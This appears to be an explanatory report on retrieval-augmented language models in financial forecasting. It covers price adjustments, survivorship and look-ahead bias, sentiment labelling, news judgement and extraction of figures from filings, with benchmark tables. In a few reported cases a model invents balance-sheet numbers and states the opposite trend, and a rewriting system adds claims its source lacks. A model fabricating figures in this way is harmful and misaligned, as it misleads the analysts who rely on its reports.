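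Share splits change old prices in a similar way. Apple's shares closed at $293.80 on 30 April 2020, the day of the earnings story in the previous section, and the company split each share into four that August. Databases that adjust for the split now show $73.45 for the same day. Calculating returns requires this adjustment, because otherwise the split would look like a 75% loss. But the adjusted prices no longer match those in text written before the split, which causes trouble when a system combines the two. An analyst's price target of $300 from April 2020 would be 2% above the real price but about four times the adjusted one. The low adjusted price is also a hint that a split was coming, which usually happens after a large rise in the share price.

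Dividends can have the same effect. FinSeer's example query for Altria (ticker MO) contains prices of about $30 from June 2015, when the shares traded at around $50, so the prices are almost certainly adjusted for later dividends.

Adjusting past figures for stock splits can also erase an earnings surprise. If analysts expected $0.52 a share and the company earned $0.54, it beat the forecast by 2 cents. After a later ten-for-one split, these figures become $0.052 and $0.054, and a database that rounds to the nearest cent will show both as $0.05.

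When Wang hides the companies' identities, he handles the price problem by rescaling dollar amounts in headlines together with the share prices, so a price target stays at the right distance from the price.

### Lists chosen with hindsight

A test can use correct figures and still give a misleading result if its data leave out companies that failed. Suppose nine of ten companies gain 10% and one goes bankrupt, wiping out its shareholders. The average return is −1%, but a database that has dropped the bankrupt company will show +10%. Researchers call this survivorship bias.

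Wang's benchmark shows how much choosing companies with hindsight can inflate returns. It contains 56 large US companies, selected because they are large today. An equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 17.2%. Beating the index with this list required no skill, but an investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would be on it.

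The advantage was smaller in 2022, when the 56 stocks lost 12.4% and SPY lost 18.6%. From January to November 2026, the 56 stocks gained 11.4%, slightly less than SPY's 12.1%. This pattern fits the hindsight explanation, because choosing today's large companies uses much more hindsight about 2020 than about 2026. However, the two portfolios also weight companies differently, so hindsight may not explain all of the 22.9-percentage-point gap in 2020.

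One remedy is to compare an agent's choices with random choices from the same list, as Wang does. Both sets of choices then benefit equally from the hindsight used to make the list. A better list for 2020 would contain the companies that were large at the start of that year, including any that later shrank or failed.

### What point-in-time databases fix

A point-in-time database keeps every version of a figure with the time it became public. In the restated earnings example, a query dated 1 April returns $1.00 and one dated 1 September returns $0.80. The same method can reproduce an index's membership on a past date. Bloomberg's server includes ready-made procedures for retrieving past lists of companies, adjusting for events such as stock splits, and looking up a figure's revision history.

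Some errors remain even when the dates are right. Suppose a vendor mistypes the $1.00 as $10.00 in February and corrects it in March. A query dated 1 March, before the correction, will return $10.00. The vendor's customers saw that figure, so it should be used to test a system that relied on the vendor, but not to test how the market reacted, because anyone who read the filing saw $1.00.

Vendors may also add a company to a database along with ten years of its past figures. If they date those figures by when the company published them, a backtest will include data that no customer could have obtained from the vendor at the time. Adding companies this way can also reintroduce survivorship bias, because a vendor expanding its coverage has more reason to add companies that still exist.

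A point-in-time database cannot correct a query for the wrong company or financial year. It also doesn't change what the language model learned in training. A model given the original figure of $1.00 may have been trained on documents that include the company's later restatement.

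## Does retrieval help a model judge the tone and importance of financial news?

In most tests, retrieval makes a model's sentiment labels slightly more accurate, mainly because headlines and tweets leave out background. The best-known study found a gain of about two percentage points. Judging whether a story is new or important is harder because it depends on what was already public, which the story may not mention, so an agent has to search for it. In a July 2026 test of 14 agents with web search, the best one fully matched analysts' judgements in only about half of the cases.

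### Adding background to a short headline

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described a system that several later ones build on. Their main example is a tweet about a battery maker, "Energizer shakes off JPMorgan's bear call", which their model first labelled neutral. The system then found an article on Seeking Alpha, an investment research website. According to the article, JPMorgan had raised its rating of the company from "underweight" to "neutral" and liked some of its plans. With this text in the prompt, the model changed its label to positive.

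To find such articles, the system removes ticker symbols from the headline and searches news sites, bank research, investment websites and social media. If the item has a date, the search covers only that period. The system then calculates how many words each result shares with the headline:

overlap = number of shared words / number of words in the smaller set

The formula treats each text as a set of words, so a repeated word counts only once. It divides by the size of the smaller set, so the extra words in a long article don't lower its score. The system keeps documents with an overlap above 0.8, splits them into paragraphs and bullet points, and adds the pieces with an overlap above 0.7 to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues preferred this method to embeddings because company names and tickers have to match exactly.

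The thresholds are strict for a short headline. If the program counts six words in the Energizer tweet, an article must contain at least five of them to pass (5/6 = 0.83). The sentence about JPMorgan's new rating shares only the two company names with the tweet, so it would score 2/6 = 0.33 and fail. If the program counts only the two names, the same sentence scores 2/2 = 1, but so does any other sentence that mentions both companies. The paper limits the count to "financially relevant" words but doesn't define them, so it is unclear which words the program would count.

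The retrieved text also gave Energizer's share price before the market opened, $50.44, and the size of its move, 0.46%, although the printed version omits the direction. An annotator who saw only the tweet would not have had this information. Including it does little harm when the task is to label tone, but anyone who used the label to forecast that day's return would be using part of that return as an input.

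### How much of the gain comes from retrieval

Zhang and colleagues advertise a gain of 15% to 48% in accuracy and F1, but this compares their whole system with other models. They had also trained their reader, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,501 labelled tweets, headlines and posts. On a separate set of 2,388 tweets, this training alone raised accuracy from 54.4% to 86.3%. The top of the advertised range matches the gap in F1 between the complete system (0.842) and the untrained Llama model (0.363). The effect of retrieval itself was much smaller:

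| Reader | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 81.3% | 0.652 | 0.708 |
| Trained Llama 7B | 86.3% | 88.1% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

With retrieval, the trained model labeled about 43 more of the 2,388 tweets correctly. F1 rose more than accuracy for both models, which suggests that retrieval helped most with the less common positive and negative tweets.

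Zhao and Welsch (2024), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Instructions and Stock Market Feedback*, repeated the experiment with a model ten times larger and nearly the same training data. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 83.4% to 88.3% on the tweets, and from 73.8% to 78.1% on Financial PhraseBank, a widely used collection of sentences from financial news. These figures are averages over ten training runs that typically varied by about two points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

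However, the larger model started about three points below the smaller one on the tweets, and both ended at around 88%. Training details therefore mattered about as much as retrieval did. Zhao and Welsch attribute the modest gain to the lack of dates and names in many tweets and headlines, which leaves little information to search with.

Giving some sources more weight than others added another two to three points. The program raised a source's weight when labels based on it agreed with the next day's return, and lowered it when they did not. The weights for Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal* rose, while Reddit's fell from 12.5% to between 2% and 3%.

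### Retrieving examples instead of facts

A system can also retrieve sentences that people have already labelled. These show how annotators treat similar wording, but they add no new information about the company. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Financial Sentiment Analysis*, used embeddings to find the six labelled sentences closest to each new one. One agent labels the new sentence using three of these examples, another checks the label using the other three, and a third settles any disagreement.

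In one case, GPT-4o without retrieval gave a positive label to a sentence about a plumbing business sponsoring a darts player. When it was given retrieved examples, which included neutral sentences about plumbing contracts and pipe makers, it changed the label to neutral, matching the annotators.

Du and colleagues also tested randomly chosen examples, so we can separate the benefit of retrieval from the benefit of seeing any examples at all. The table gives accuracy without the discussion between agents.

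| Test | Reader | No examples | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank, unanimous labels | GPT-3.5 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 91.9% |
| PhraseBank, unanimous labels | GPT-4o | 92.8% | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| PhraseBank, all sentences | GPT-3.5 | 66.7% | 71.3% | 80.0% |
| PhraseBank, all sentences | GPT-4o | 78.9% | 80.7% | 83.6% |
| Tweets | GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 79.5% |
| Tweets | GPT-4o | 59.8% | 74.3% | 76.6% |

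Retrieved examples helped the older GPT-3.5 a lot, but for GPT-4o they were only two or three points better than random ones. On the tweets, GPT-4o gained 14.5 points from random examples and 2.3 more from retrieval. Without examples, it probably interpreted most of the tweets correctly but used the labels differently from the annotators. The discussion between agents added less than half a point to GPT-4o's accuracy on each test.

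Even these gains may be somewhat overstated. Du and colleagues split each collection at random, so sentences about the same company and event could appear in both the test set and the examples available for retrieval. A bank labeling news about companies missing from its collection would have fewer close matches to retrieve.

### Asking the model to explain the sentence

*Self-explanatory and Retrieval-augmented LLMs for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Pallucchini, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "retrieval" to describe a system, FLEX, that rewrites sentences instead of searching outside documents. A small language model, Mistral 7B, writes several more explicit versions of each sentence, and a program picks one. The chosen version must be close enough in meaning to the original, as measured by embeddings, and have a lower perplexity, meaning that a language model finds its wording more predictable.

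Without any training on the task, Mistral correctly labelled 75.1% of the PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed, and 85.3% when it was given the rewritten sentences. For example, it first labelled as negative a statement that a company's "net loss narrowed" from €1.5 million to €123,000. The rewritten version added that this reflected "a notable improvement", and Mistral labelled it positive. The gain therefore came from stating a conclusion that the model could already have drawn from the original.

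The rewriting can also remove or invent information. The headline "EXL beats profit estimates, cuts sales outlook" became a sentence that explained the good profit but left out the lower sales outlook, which a trader would probably want to know about. Mistral's label changed from negative to positive, and this counted as an improvement because the annotators had chosen positive.

In another case, a post about the home builder Ryland mentioned SPY, the S&P 500 fund. FLEX turned this into a claim that Ryland's shares were trading below the index, which the post didn't say. The label was again correct, so a test that scores only labels can't detect such errors.

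### When the label is really a return

Chaithra, Kadimisetty and Mohan (2025), in *Adaptive Financial Sentiment Analysis for NIFTY 50 via Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested a Llama model on headlines about companies in the NIFTY 50, an index of large Indian companies. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on headlines that people had labelled, then gave it related headlines from sources such as *Mint* and *The Economic Times*. Accuracy rose from 55.2% without retrieval to 60.9% with it.

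Chaithra and colleagues labelled the test headlines using share returns rather than human judgement. A headline was positive if the share's next-day return was more than one standard deviation above its 30-day average, negative if it was more than one standard deviation below, and neutral otherwise. The test therefore measures how well a model forecasts returns, so a model that reads the tone perfectly can still score badly.

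Of the 6,134 headlines, 4,123 counted as neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be 67.2% accurate. Every version tested was less accurate than that. The best reached 66.5% with recent share prices added to the prompt, mostly because the model then answered "neutral" more often.

They also report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. The always-neutral program would score 0.540. The model scored 0.538 without retrieval and 0.572 with it, so retrieval may have helped a little. But part of that gain could come from hindsight, because the system searches a three-day window centred on the headline's date and can retrieve articles from the following day.

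### What models can do without retrieval

Newer models leave less room for retrieval to improve accuracy on clear sentences. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed. Without retrieval or training on the task, it labelled 93.6% correctly, leaving about 145 errors for retrieval to fix. Qwen 2.5, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 92.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Always answering "neutral" would score about 61%, and a well-known dictionary of positive and negative financial words scored 64.3%.

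A few older models made for finance scored up to 99.9% on PhraseBank, but their developers had trained them on it. Zhang and colleagues left one such model, FinBERT, out of their PhraseBank comparison for this reason. High scores on this test are also a poor guide to profit. Bisharat and Hean found no significant link between any model's labels for 221 earnings releases and the next day's returns.

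Scores are much lower on the full collection of 4,846 sentences, which includes those the annotators disagreed on. In *FinSentLLM*, by Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 scored 93.5% on the sentences all annotators agreed on but 80.7% on the full collection. Llama 3.1, a free model with 8 billion parameters, scored 80.4% on the full collection in *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), so a larger model did not help much here.

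### How often people agree

Sixteen people with a background in finance labelled the sentences in PhraseBank, with five to eight of them reading each one. They were unanimous on fewer than half of the sentences. GPT-5's published results on overlapping parts of the collection allow an approximate calculation of its accuracy at each level of agreement.

| Annotators who chose the same label | Sentences | Share of collection | GPT-5's accuracy |
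|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,264 | 46.7% | 93% |
| At least three-quarters, but not all | 1,189 | 24.5% | 79% |
| Between half and three-quarters | 1,393 | 28.7% | 61% |

The official label is the one that most annotators chose. For sentences in the bottom row, an individual annotator picked that label between 50% and 75% of the time. GPT-5 picked it 61% of the time, about as often as an individual annotator did. Many of its answers marked wrong in this row are probably defensible readings.

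This limits what retrieval can achieve on such a test. It can help when annotators disagreed because a sentence left out a fact that only some of them knew, but not when they used different standards. Bharti Airtel's profit, for example, was up on the year but below the analysts' estimate. Retrieving the estimate would show a model the shortfall, but not whether the annotators cared about it.

### Why old news requires a search

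A person or program can usually judge a story's tone from its wording, but has to know what was published earlier to tell whether the news is new. An annotator would label a headline positive even if it only repeated last month's good results. A language model may remember some earlier news from its training, but not anything published after its training cutoff, and it may not recall the exact wording of a company's earlier forecast.

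Old news matters to investors because other people trade on it. Tetlock measured how stale a story was by comparing its text with earlier articles about the same company, and found that prices reversed after stale stories. These reversals suggest that some investors had mistaken old information for new. Fedyk and Hodson found that prices reacted more to articles combining several old stories than to plain reprints, which fits the trouble professionals had recognising such combinations.

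Tetlock's measure is closely related to the overlap filter of Zhang and colleagues, since both compare the wording of two texts. In the sentiment system, high overlap means that an article can help explain the headline. If the article is also older than the headline, high overlap is a sign that the headline may not be news. A program that stores the dates of its search results could use the score both to find helpful articles and to identify headlines that may not be news.

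Similar wording is only a hint, though, because a small change in wording can be the important news. Suppose a company changes its forecast from a "segment result margin around 20%" to a "segment result margin up to 20%". The phrases share four of the shorter one's five words, an overlap of 0.8. But 20% is now a maximum instead of a target, which is bad news for shareholders.

The relevant earlier information may also concern another company, such as a supplier or a rival. *Graph-Augmented Retrieval for Cross-Entity Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a system that used 255 articles to map how 59 companies influence one another. Its search can follow up to two links from one company to another. In a test with 100 questions, it covered more of the relevant connections than an ordinary embedding search but was less precise. The test did not include a model without retrieval, so it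 doesn't show how much either search improved on the model's own knowledge.

### Testing newness, importance and direction

Harris (2026), in *Frontier Financial Judgement*, tested whether agents can pick out the news that matters. Hedge fund and equity analysts invented 82 plausible events at real companies that make chips or supply chip makers, such as Nvidia and ASML. A language model turned each event into a realistic article. Harris bundled each invented article with five recent real articles and two older company documents, for a total of 656 items.

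For every item, an agent had to decide three things:

- whether the information was new
- how important it was for the company's value (none, low, medium or high)
- whether its effect was positive, negative, neutral or unclear.

The agents could search the web for earlier information. But because the events were fictional, no search could reveal what the share price did afterwards. This avoids the look-ahead bias that can affect tests on real past news.

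In one of the invented articles, a company describes a gross margin of 43% for the year as consistent with its original forecast. The article sounds reassuring, but the company's latest forecast was between 44.5% and 45%, so the statement amounts to a cut of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. An agent that read only the article, without the earlier information, could not know about the cut.

The table shows results for six of the 14 agents. The first four percentage columns cover the 82 invented articles, and the last gives the share of recent real articles that each agent flagged as both new and important.

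| Agent | All three labels correct | Newness correct | Importance correct | Direction correct | Recent real articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 70.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.0% | 69.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.2% | 70.7% | 51.2% | 56.1% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 68.3% | 53.7% | 51.2% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0% | 68.3% | 51.2% | 59.8% | 34.9% |
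| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.6% | 76.8% | 50.0% | 62.2% | 44.9% |

GPT-5.5 got all three labels right in 43 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 42, a difference too small to tell which is better. All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.1, which came out that September, and newer models may do better.

The newness scores make the models look better than they are, because the analysts had labelled 64 of the 82 events as new. A program that called every event new would be right 78.0% of the time, and only GPT-5.5 did better. Such a program would be useless in practice because it would flag every old or trivial item in the bundle.

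Importance was the hardest label. Across all 14 agents, 49.0% of the importance labels were correct, against 54.0% for direction and 65.2% for newness. People probably disagree most about importance too. Harris accepts more than one answer for some borderline events and says other professionals might have chosen different labels, but he doesn't report how often a second analyst would match the first. If two analysts agreed on all three labels in only 70% of cases, for example, 52.4% would be a much better result than it seems.

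### Finding the facts but missing the point

Some of the errors were clearly more than differences of opinion. In one of Harris's invented articles, a company's forecast changes from "around 20%" to "up to 20%". The analysts labelled this new, highly important and negative. None of the 14 agents gave that answer, and 11 called it old news with no importance. They matched the company, period and number to the earlier forecast but overlooked the change in wording.

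As with Alphabet's results, year-on-year growth was the wrong comparison when a company forecast that its quarterly revenue would be 10% higher than a year before. All 14 agents recognised the forecast as new and called it positive. The analysts labelled it negative because the figures implied a fall of at least 9% from the previous quarter, and the company had earlier said that revenue would rise.

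Models that searched more did not reliably give better answers. GPT-5.4 mini made 2,115 searches over the whole test and got 54.1% of the individual labels right, while GPT-5.5 made 945 and got 71.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 made 206 searches and did about as well as GPT-5.4, which made 2,041. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one of them searched more or less. Every agent had access to search, so the test also can't measure how much retrieval contributed.

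A higher price did not guarantee better results either. Claude Opus 4.8 got 59.8% of the individual labels right across the 82 cases at a cost of $206.46, while DeepSeek V4 Flash got 58.1% right for $0.97.

### The cost of false alarms

An agent that filters news has to ignore most of what it reads. Across all 14 agents, the agents raised an alarm for about 21% of the recent real articles, compared with 0.6% of the older company documents. They could evidently tell that an old annual report was not news, but had much more trouble dismissing recent articles that repeated an announcement or were only weakly connected to the company.

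These rates are approximate because no analyst labelled the real articles individually. Harris collected them from the three days before he finalized the test's contents, and some may have contained important news, so a very low rate could also mean that an agent is too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 1.2% of the recent articles, but it got all three labels right for 43.8% of the new events, compared with 50.0% for GPT-5.5.

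Even so, the differences are large enough to matter to a user. An analyst might receive 1,000 articles a day, of which 10 contain important news. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol would wrongly flag about 12 of the other 990 as important, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would wrongly flag about 444. The analyst could check 12 articles quickly, but checking 444 would take most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

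## How often does the system find and report the right figures from company filings?

The best systems now correctly answer about nine in ten straightforward questions about one filing. They do much worse when the answer depends on several companies or years, or on an accounting adjustment.

An error in a retrieved figure carries through to the forecast. Suppose a company earned $1.60 a share in 2023, $2.00 in 2024 and $2.20 in 2025, and analysts expect $2.50 for 2026. A simple forecast that repeats 2025's growth of 10% gives $2.42, slightly below the estimate. If the system retrieves the 2023 figure instead of the 2024 one, growth appears to be 37.5% and the forecast becomes $3.03. The system now predicts that the company will easily beat the estimate, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

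### Questions about one filing

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) introduced *FinanceBench* as a minimum standard, with questions such as "What is Boeing's FY2022 cost of goods sold?" GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered only 29 of 150 questions correctly, and Llama 2 also got 29 right. Fortune (2023) reported that Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers, while GPT-4-Turbo gave 20 and left the rest unanswered, which does less harm to a forecast than answering wrongly.

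Scores on the same 150 questions are now far higher. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave a model tools to search a collection of filings averaging 143 pages, find a phrase within one, open it at a chosen line and summarise its notes.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 24% |
| Agent with keyword search tools | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini with the four tools | 92% |
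| GPT-5-mini given the right page | 94% |

GPT-5-mini scored only two percentage points lower (three questions) when it had to find the page itself. However, the results table doesn't name the model behind the two lowest scores, so part of the improvement may come from using a better model to read the filings. The agent also used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search. Because the questions have been public since 2023, newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

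### Questions that resemble an analyst's work

Agents still make many mistakes on harder questions. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests them on 450 private questions of the kind a junior investment banker might face. Answers can earn partial credit, but they score zero if they fail any check that Vals AI treats as essential. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. The table shows any model's best score on some of the question types.

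| Question type | Best score |
|---|---|
| Comparing results with estimates and company forecasts | 84.8% |
| Extracting figures and calculating ratios | 81.8% |
| Tracking changes in what a company discloses | 74.5% |
| Adjusting reported profit | 60.5% |
| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Analysing the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Building a financial model | 34.5% |

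Paying more for a model adds little accuracy on this task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% at $8.35 per question, while GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.9% at $0.10.

*Finance Agent Benchmark (2025)* describes the first version, which has 537 expert-written questions, mainly about documents published after most models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's o3 had the top score on that version, 48.3%, according to The Decoder. The rise to 65.4% understates the progress since then, because Vals AI has made the questions harder and the grading stricter. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 64.4% on Vals AI's previous version but 51.5% on the current one.

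Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BigFinanceBench*, graded ten agents on each step of their work on 928 research questions. The best agent earned 58.8% of the points, and all ten got fewer than 45% of the final answers right. The scores are low partly because the question writers kept only questions that their own agent and at least one other leading system had answered wrongly.

### Comparing companies and years

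*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy falls when a model has to rely on retrieved passages. It used 2,472 filings from 43 companies and 7,500 questions, with 2,500 each on details within one filing, comparisons between companies, and changes at one company over several years. A language model wrote the questions, and people checked the ones that passed automatic tests.

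| Kind of question | Human experts | GPT-5 with the right passages | GPT-5 with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail within one filing | 92.4% | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Comparison between companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| Changes over several years | 85.9% | 43.5% | 18.8% |

The last column shows the best result from any retrieval method. The size of the fall is approximate, because GPT-5 could also search the web in the tests behind the middle column, and the last column covers only 500 questions of each kind. The 500 questions about comparisons and the 500 about changes over time also exclude any that need more than five passages.

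Even when given the right passages, GPT-5 scored far below the 94% that GPT-5-mini reached on FinanceBench. The questions are harder than FinanceBench's, and an answer must be complete to count as correct. On the detail questions, another 41% of GPT-5's answers were partly right, and 15% contained factual errors.

Training a model on finance did not solve the problem. When given the right passages, Fin-R1, a small financial model, scored 57.5% on detail questions, the highest of any model. It scored only 3.3% on comparisons. With retrieved passages, its best score on detail questions fell to 10.8%.

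Jiang and colleagues tested BM25, two embedding models, and a combination of BM25 and embeddings, with and without reranking, and gave the top five passages to the model that answered the questions. The best method placed the right passage among its top ten for only 45% of the detail questions. BM25 found evidence from the right year more often than embeddings did (94.3% against 74.7%), probably because a year is an exact string of characters. Embeddings were better at finding evidence about more than one company, but did so for only 23.8% of comparisons.

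These searches ran once, so the results do not show how an agent that can search again would do.

### Short queries from analysts

Analysts often leave out details that test questions include. *FINDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,703 queries from a service used by hedge funds and investment banks. One example is "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue". The system has to work out that MS means Morgan Stanley and CAGR means compound annual growth rate, and "recent" does not specify which years to use.

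In a test on a tenth of these queries, the best embedding model retrieved about 26% of the information in the experts' reference answers, and BM25 retrieved about 12%. When experts rewrote 500 queries in full, the best model's precision rose from 25.7% to 33.9%, so ambiguity explains only part of the difficulty.

Four language models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 9 to 10 out of 100 for correctness without any documents, 29 to 34 with retrieved passages, and 60 to 68 with the right section of the filing. The gap between the last two results shows how much imperfect retrieval lowered the scores. Newer models would probably do better.

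### Searching again or remembering

A system that answers many questions about the same accounts could store the figures instead of searching for them each time. In *Architecture Matters More Than Scale*, Liu and colleagues compared four designs using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 492 separate questions and 500 conversations, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within a small tolerance.

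| Design | Separate questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole excerpt in the prompt | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| Retrieval of 12 facts per question | 31.1% | 52.8% |
| Memory with one labelled figure per record | 42.3% | 46.6% |
| Memory of free text | 29.3% | 43.2% |

Labelled records, such as "operating margin | 2020 = 12.5%", helped when the question named the figure and the year. They worked less well for follow-up questions such as "what about the following year?", where the model first has to work out which figure the user means. Retrieval did best in conversations because each new search gave the system a chance to recover from an earlier mistake. But when the first answer was wrong, an average of 69% of the later answers were wrong too.

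Retrieval's poor result on separate questions is weak evidence of how it would perform on long filings, because the excerpts tested were short enough to fit in the prompt. Searching them could only leave out figures the model needed.

Liu and colleagues also had the Llama model grade the answers. It marked 63.8% of the free-text memory system's conversational answers as correct, although only 43.2% had the right number. Islam and colleagues had experts check the original FinanceBench answers by hand, but most of the newer tests in this section use language models as graders. These graders are mostly much stronger than the Llama model and have reference answers or detailed checklists, but they could still mark a fluent answer with a wrong number as correct.

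### How the errors arise

The shares below do not add up to 100% because they come from different tests, which count errors in different ways.

Some errors occur because the search misses the relevant passage. A BM25 search for the Morgan Stanley query would look for "MS", which that passage may never use. Jiang and colleagues reported that the search returned none of the needed passages for 75.4% of comparisons between companies. Retrieving more passages helps only up to a point. *FinSAgent (2026)* uses several specialised search agents and about 35 passages per question. Its full version scored 76 for evidence coverage on FinanceBench, below the 80 scored by a simpler version.

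A system may also use figures for the wrong company or period. In one *Fin-RATE* case, a model comparing the finances of Cadiz and Houston credited Cadiz with Houston's improvement in liquidity, although Cadiz's cash position had worsened. It also mixed figures from 2021 into an analysis of 2020. Incomplete searches make such errors more likely, and for 57.6% of questions about several companies, the search missed at least one of the companies. Structured data do not prevent these errors. In Kim and Huang's test, most of the best set-up's errors came from using the wrong period.

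The reader can also find the right figures but misread them. Another model correctly took two revenue shares, 70% and 65%, from a company's filings but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise. Such date errors made up 5.0% of the errors on questions about changes over time, while 35.4% came from misunderstanding the question, often by summarising each year instead of describing the trend.

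A related mistake is choosing the wrong definition. One of Vals AI's questions asks whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate, which depends on the share of premiums it spent on medical care. For 2020, the correct calculation is $86,264 million / $100,055 million = 86.2%, above the strictest minimum of 85%. Dividing by premium and service revenue together ($103,800 million) gives 83.1%, which would wrongly put Centene below that minimum. The agent in the published example chose the right figure and explained the difference.

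Calculations can be wrong even when the inputs are right. One *BigFinanceBench* question gives a scenario for the online learning company Udemy, whose business customers pay $527.20 million a year. If spending by existing customers falls to 97% of that amount and new customers add $25 million, the total becomes 527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = $536.38 million, an increase of 1.74%. An agent that left out the new customers would report a 3% fall.

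Among attempts that used the right sources and definitions, Wang and colleagues found that most agents had similar calculation scores. These scores depended much more on the question than on the agent. When all attempts count, calculation appears to be the agents' weakest skill, because wrong inputs produce wrong results.

Finally, a citation may not support the answer. In a third *Fin-RATE* case, a model failed to extract a company's current assets and liabilities from its balance sheet. It made up numbers instead and reported the opposite of the true trend. A link to that balance sheet would look convincing, but the made-up numbers would not be in it.

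An answer can match its source and still be wrong, because the source may not answer the question. In the test by Choi and colleagues, models given retrieved passages scored between 75 and 85 out of 100 for faithfulness, which measures whether the passages support the answer's claims, but only 29 to 32 for correctness. Checking citations would therefore catch invented figures but miss many answers that accurately report the wrong passage.

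### What stronger models have improved

Stronger models now make few mistakes when reading a single page, as GPT-5-mini's 94% on FinanceBench shows. Developers can reduce arithmetic errors by having a program do the calculations. *FinVeriQA (2026)*, for example, computes every number in Python and checks the cited evidence in a separate step. The answer will still be wrong if the agent chooses the wrong formula or year.

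When the system searches only once, search errors depend less on the model that reads the results. A better model cannot recover a figure that is missing from its five passages, although it can decline to answer. If the model can search again and open whole documents, a stronger one can correct a poor first search, but at a higher cost. *BigFinanceBench* suggests that better agents now gain most of their advantage from searching, because agents differ more in how often they find the right figures and definitions than in how well they calculate afterwards.

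More accurate answers do not always come with better citations. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional customer story, reports on tests by Hebbia, which makes AI tools for finance. Claude Fable 5 was about 20% more accurate on financial documents than the model it would replace, but its rate of matching citations was about the same.

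## Does the model already know the outcome it is asked to predict?

A model often knows the outcome if the forecast date falls before its training cutoff. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A backtest using the Kodak headline would therefore count the model's answer as a correct forecast even if the headline had not affected it.

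Filtering the retrieved documents by date does not solve this problem. The filter controls only the text in the prompt, and the model already learned about Kodak's jump from its training data. Hindsight can also change how a model reads an old document. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might label it optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might label it negative.

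Retrieved material may help a model recall outcomes from its training data. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for Apple's month-end share prices from before its training cutoff, its answers implied the right direction of change in 73% of months. This rose to 84% when they added the previous two months' prices to the prompt. With those prices added, the direction was right in only 56% of months after the cutoff, though that figure covers about ten months.

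### From hidden names to exact prices

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the problem. Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, and repeated the test with "Blahblahblah" in place of the company's name and products. They simulated a strategy that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news, holding each position for a day and ignoring trading costs.

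Hiding company names raised profits on headlines from the model's training period. It should have lowered them if the model was remembering returns. With Thomson Reuters headlines about S&P 500 companies, the average daily return rose from 0.107% to 0.138% when names were hidden. With headlines collected from the web, it rose from 0.251% to 0.310%, although that difference could more easily be due to chance.

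Glasserman and Lin call this a distraction effect, because general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's reading of the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 judged "Pfizer to buy Allergan in 160 billion deal" to be bad news for Allergan, but good news when Allergan's name was hidden. Allergan's shares first rose 6%, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed about six months later. The model may have been influenced by the later collapse, which did not help it forecast the next day's return. Knowing later events can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it. The comparison measures only the net effect, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 had memorised few returns.

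Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o's memory directly by asking it for figures on particular dates. The table compares its answers for dates before and after its training cutoff in October 2023.

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| The same, given the previous two days' levels | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction of the day's move, given those levels | 80.8% correct | 54.4% correct |
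| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |

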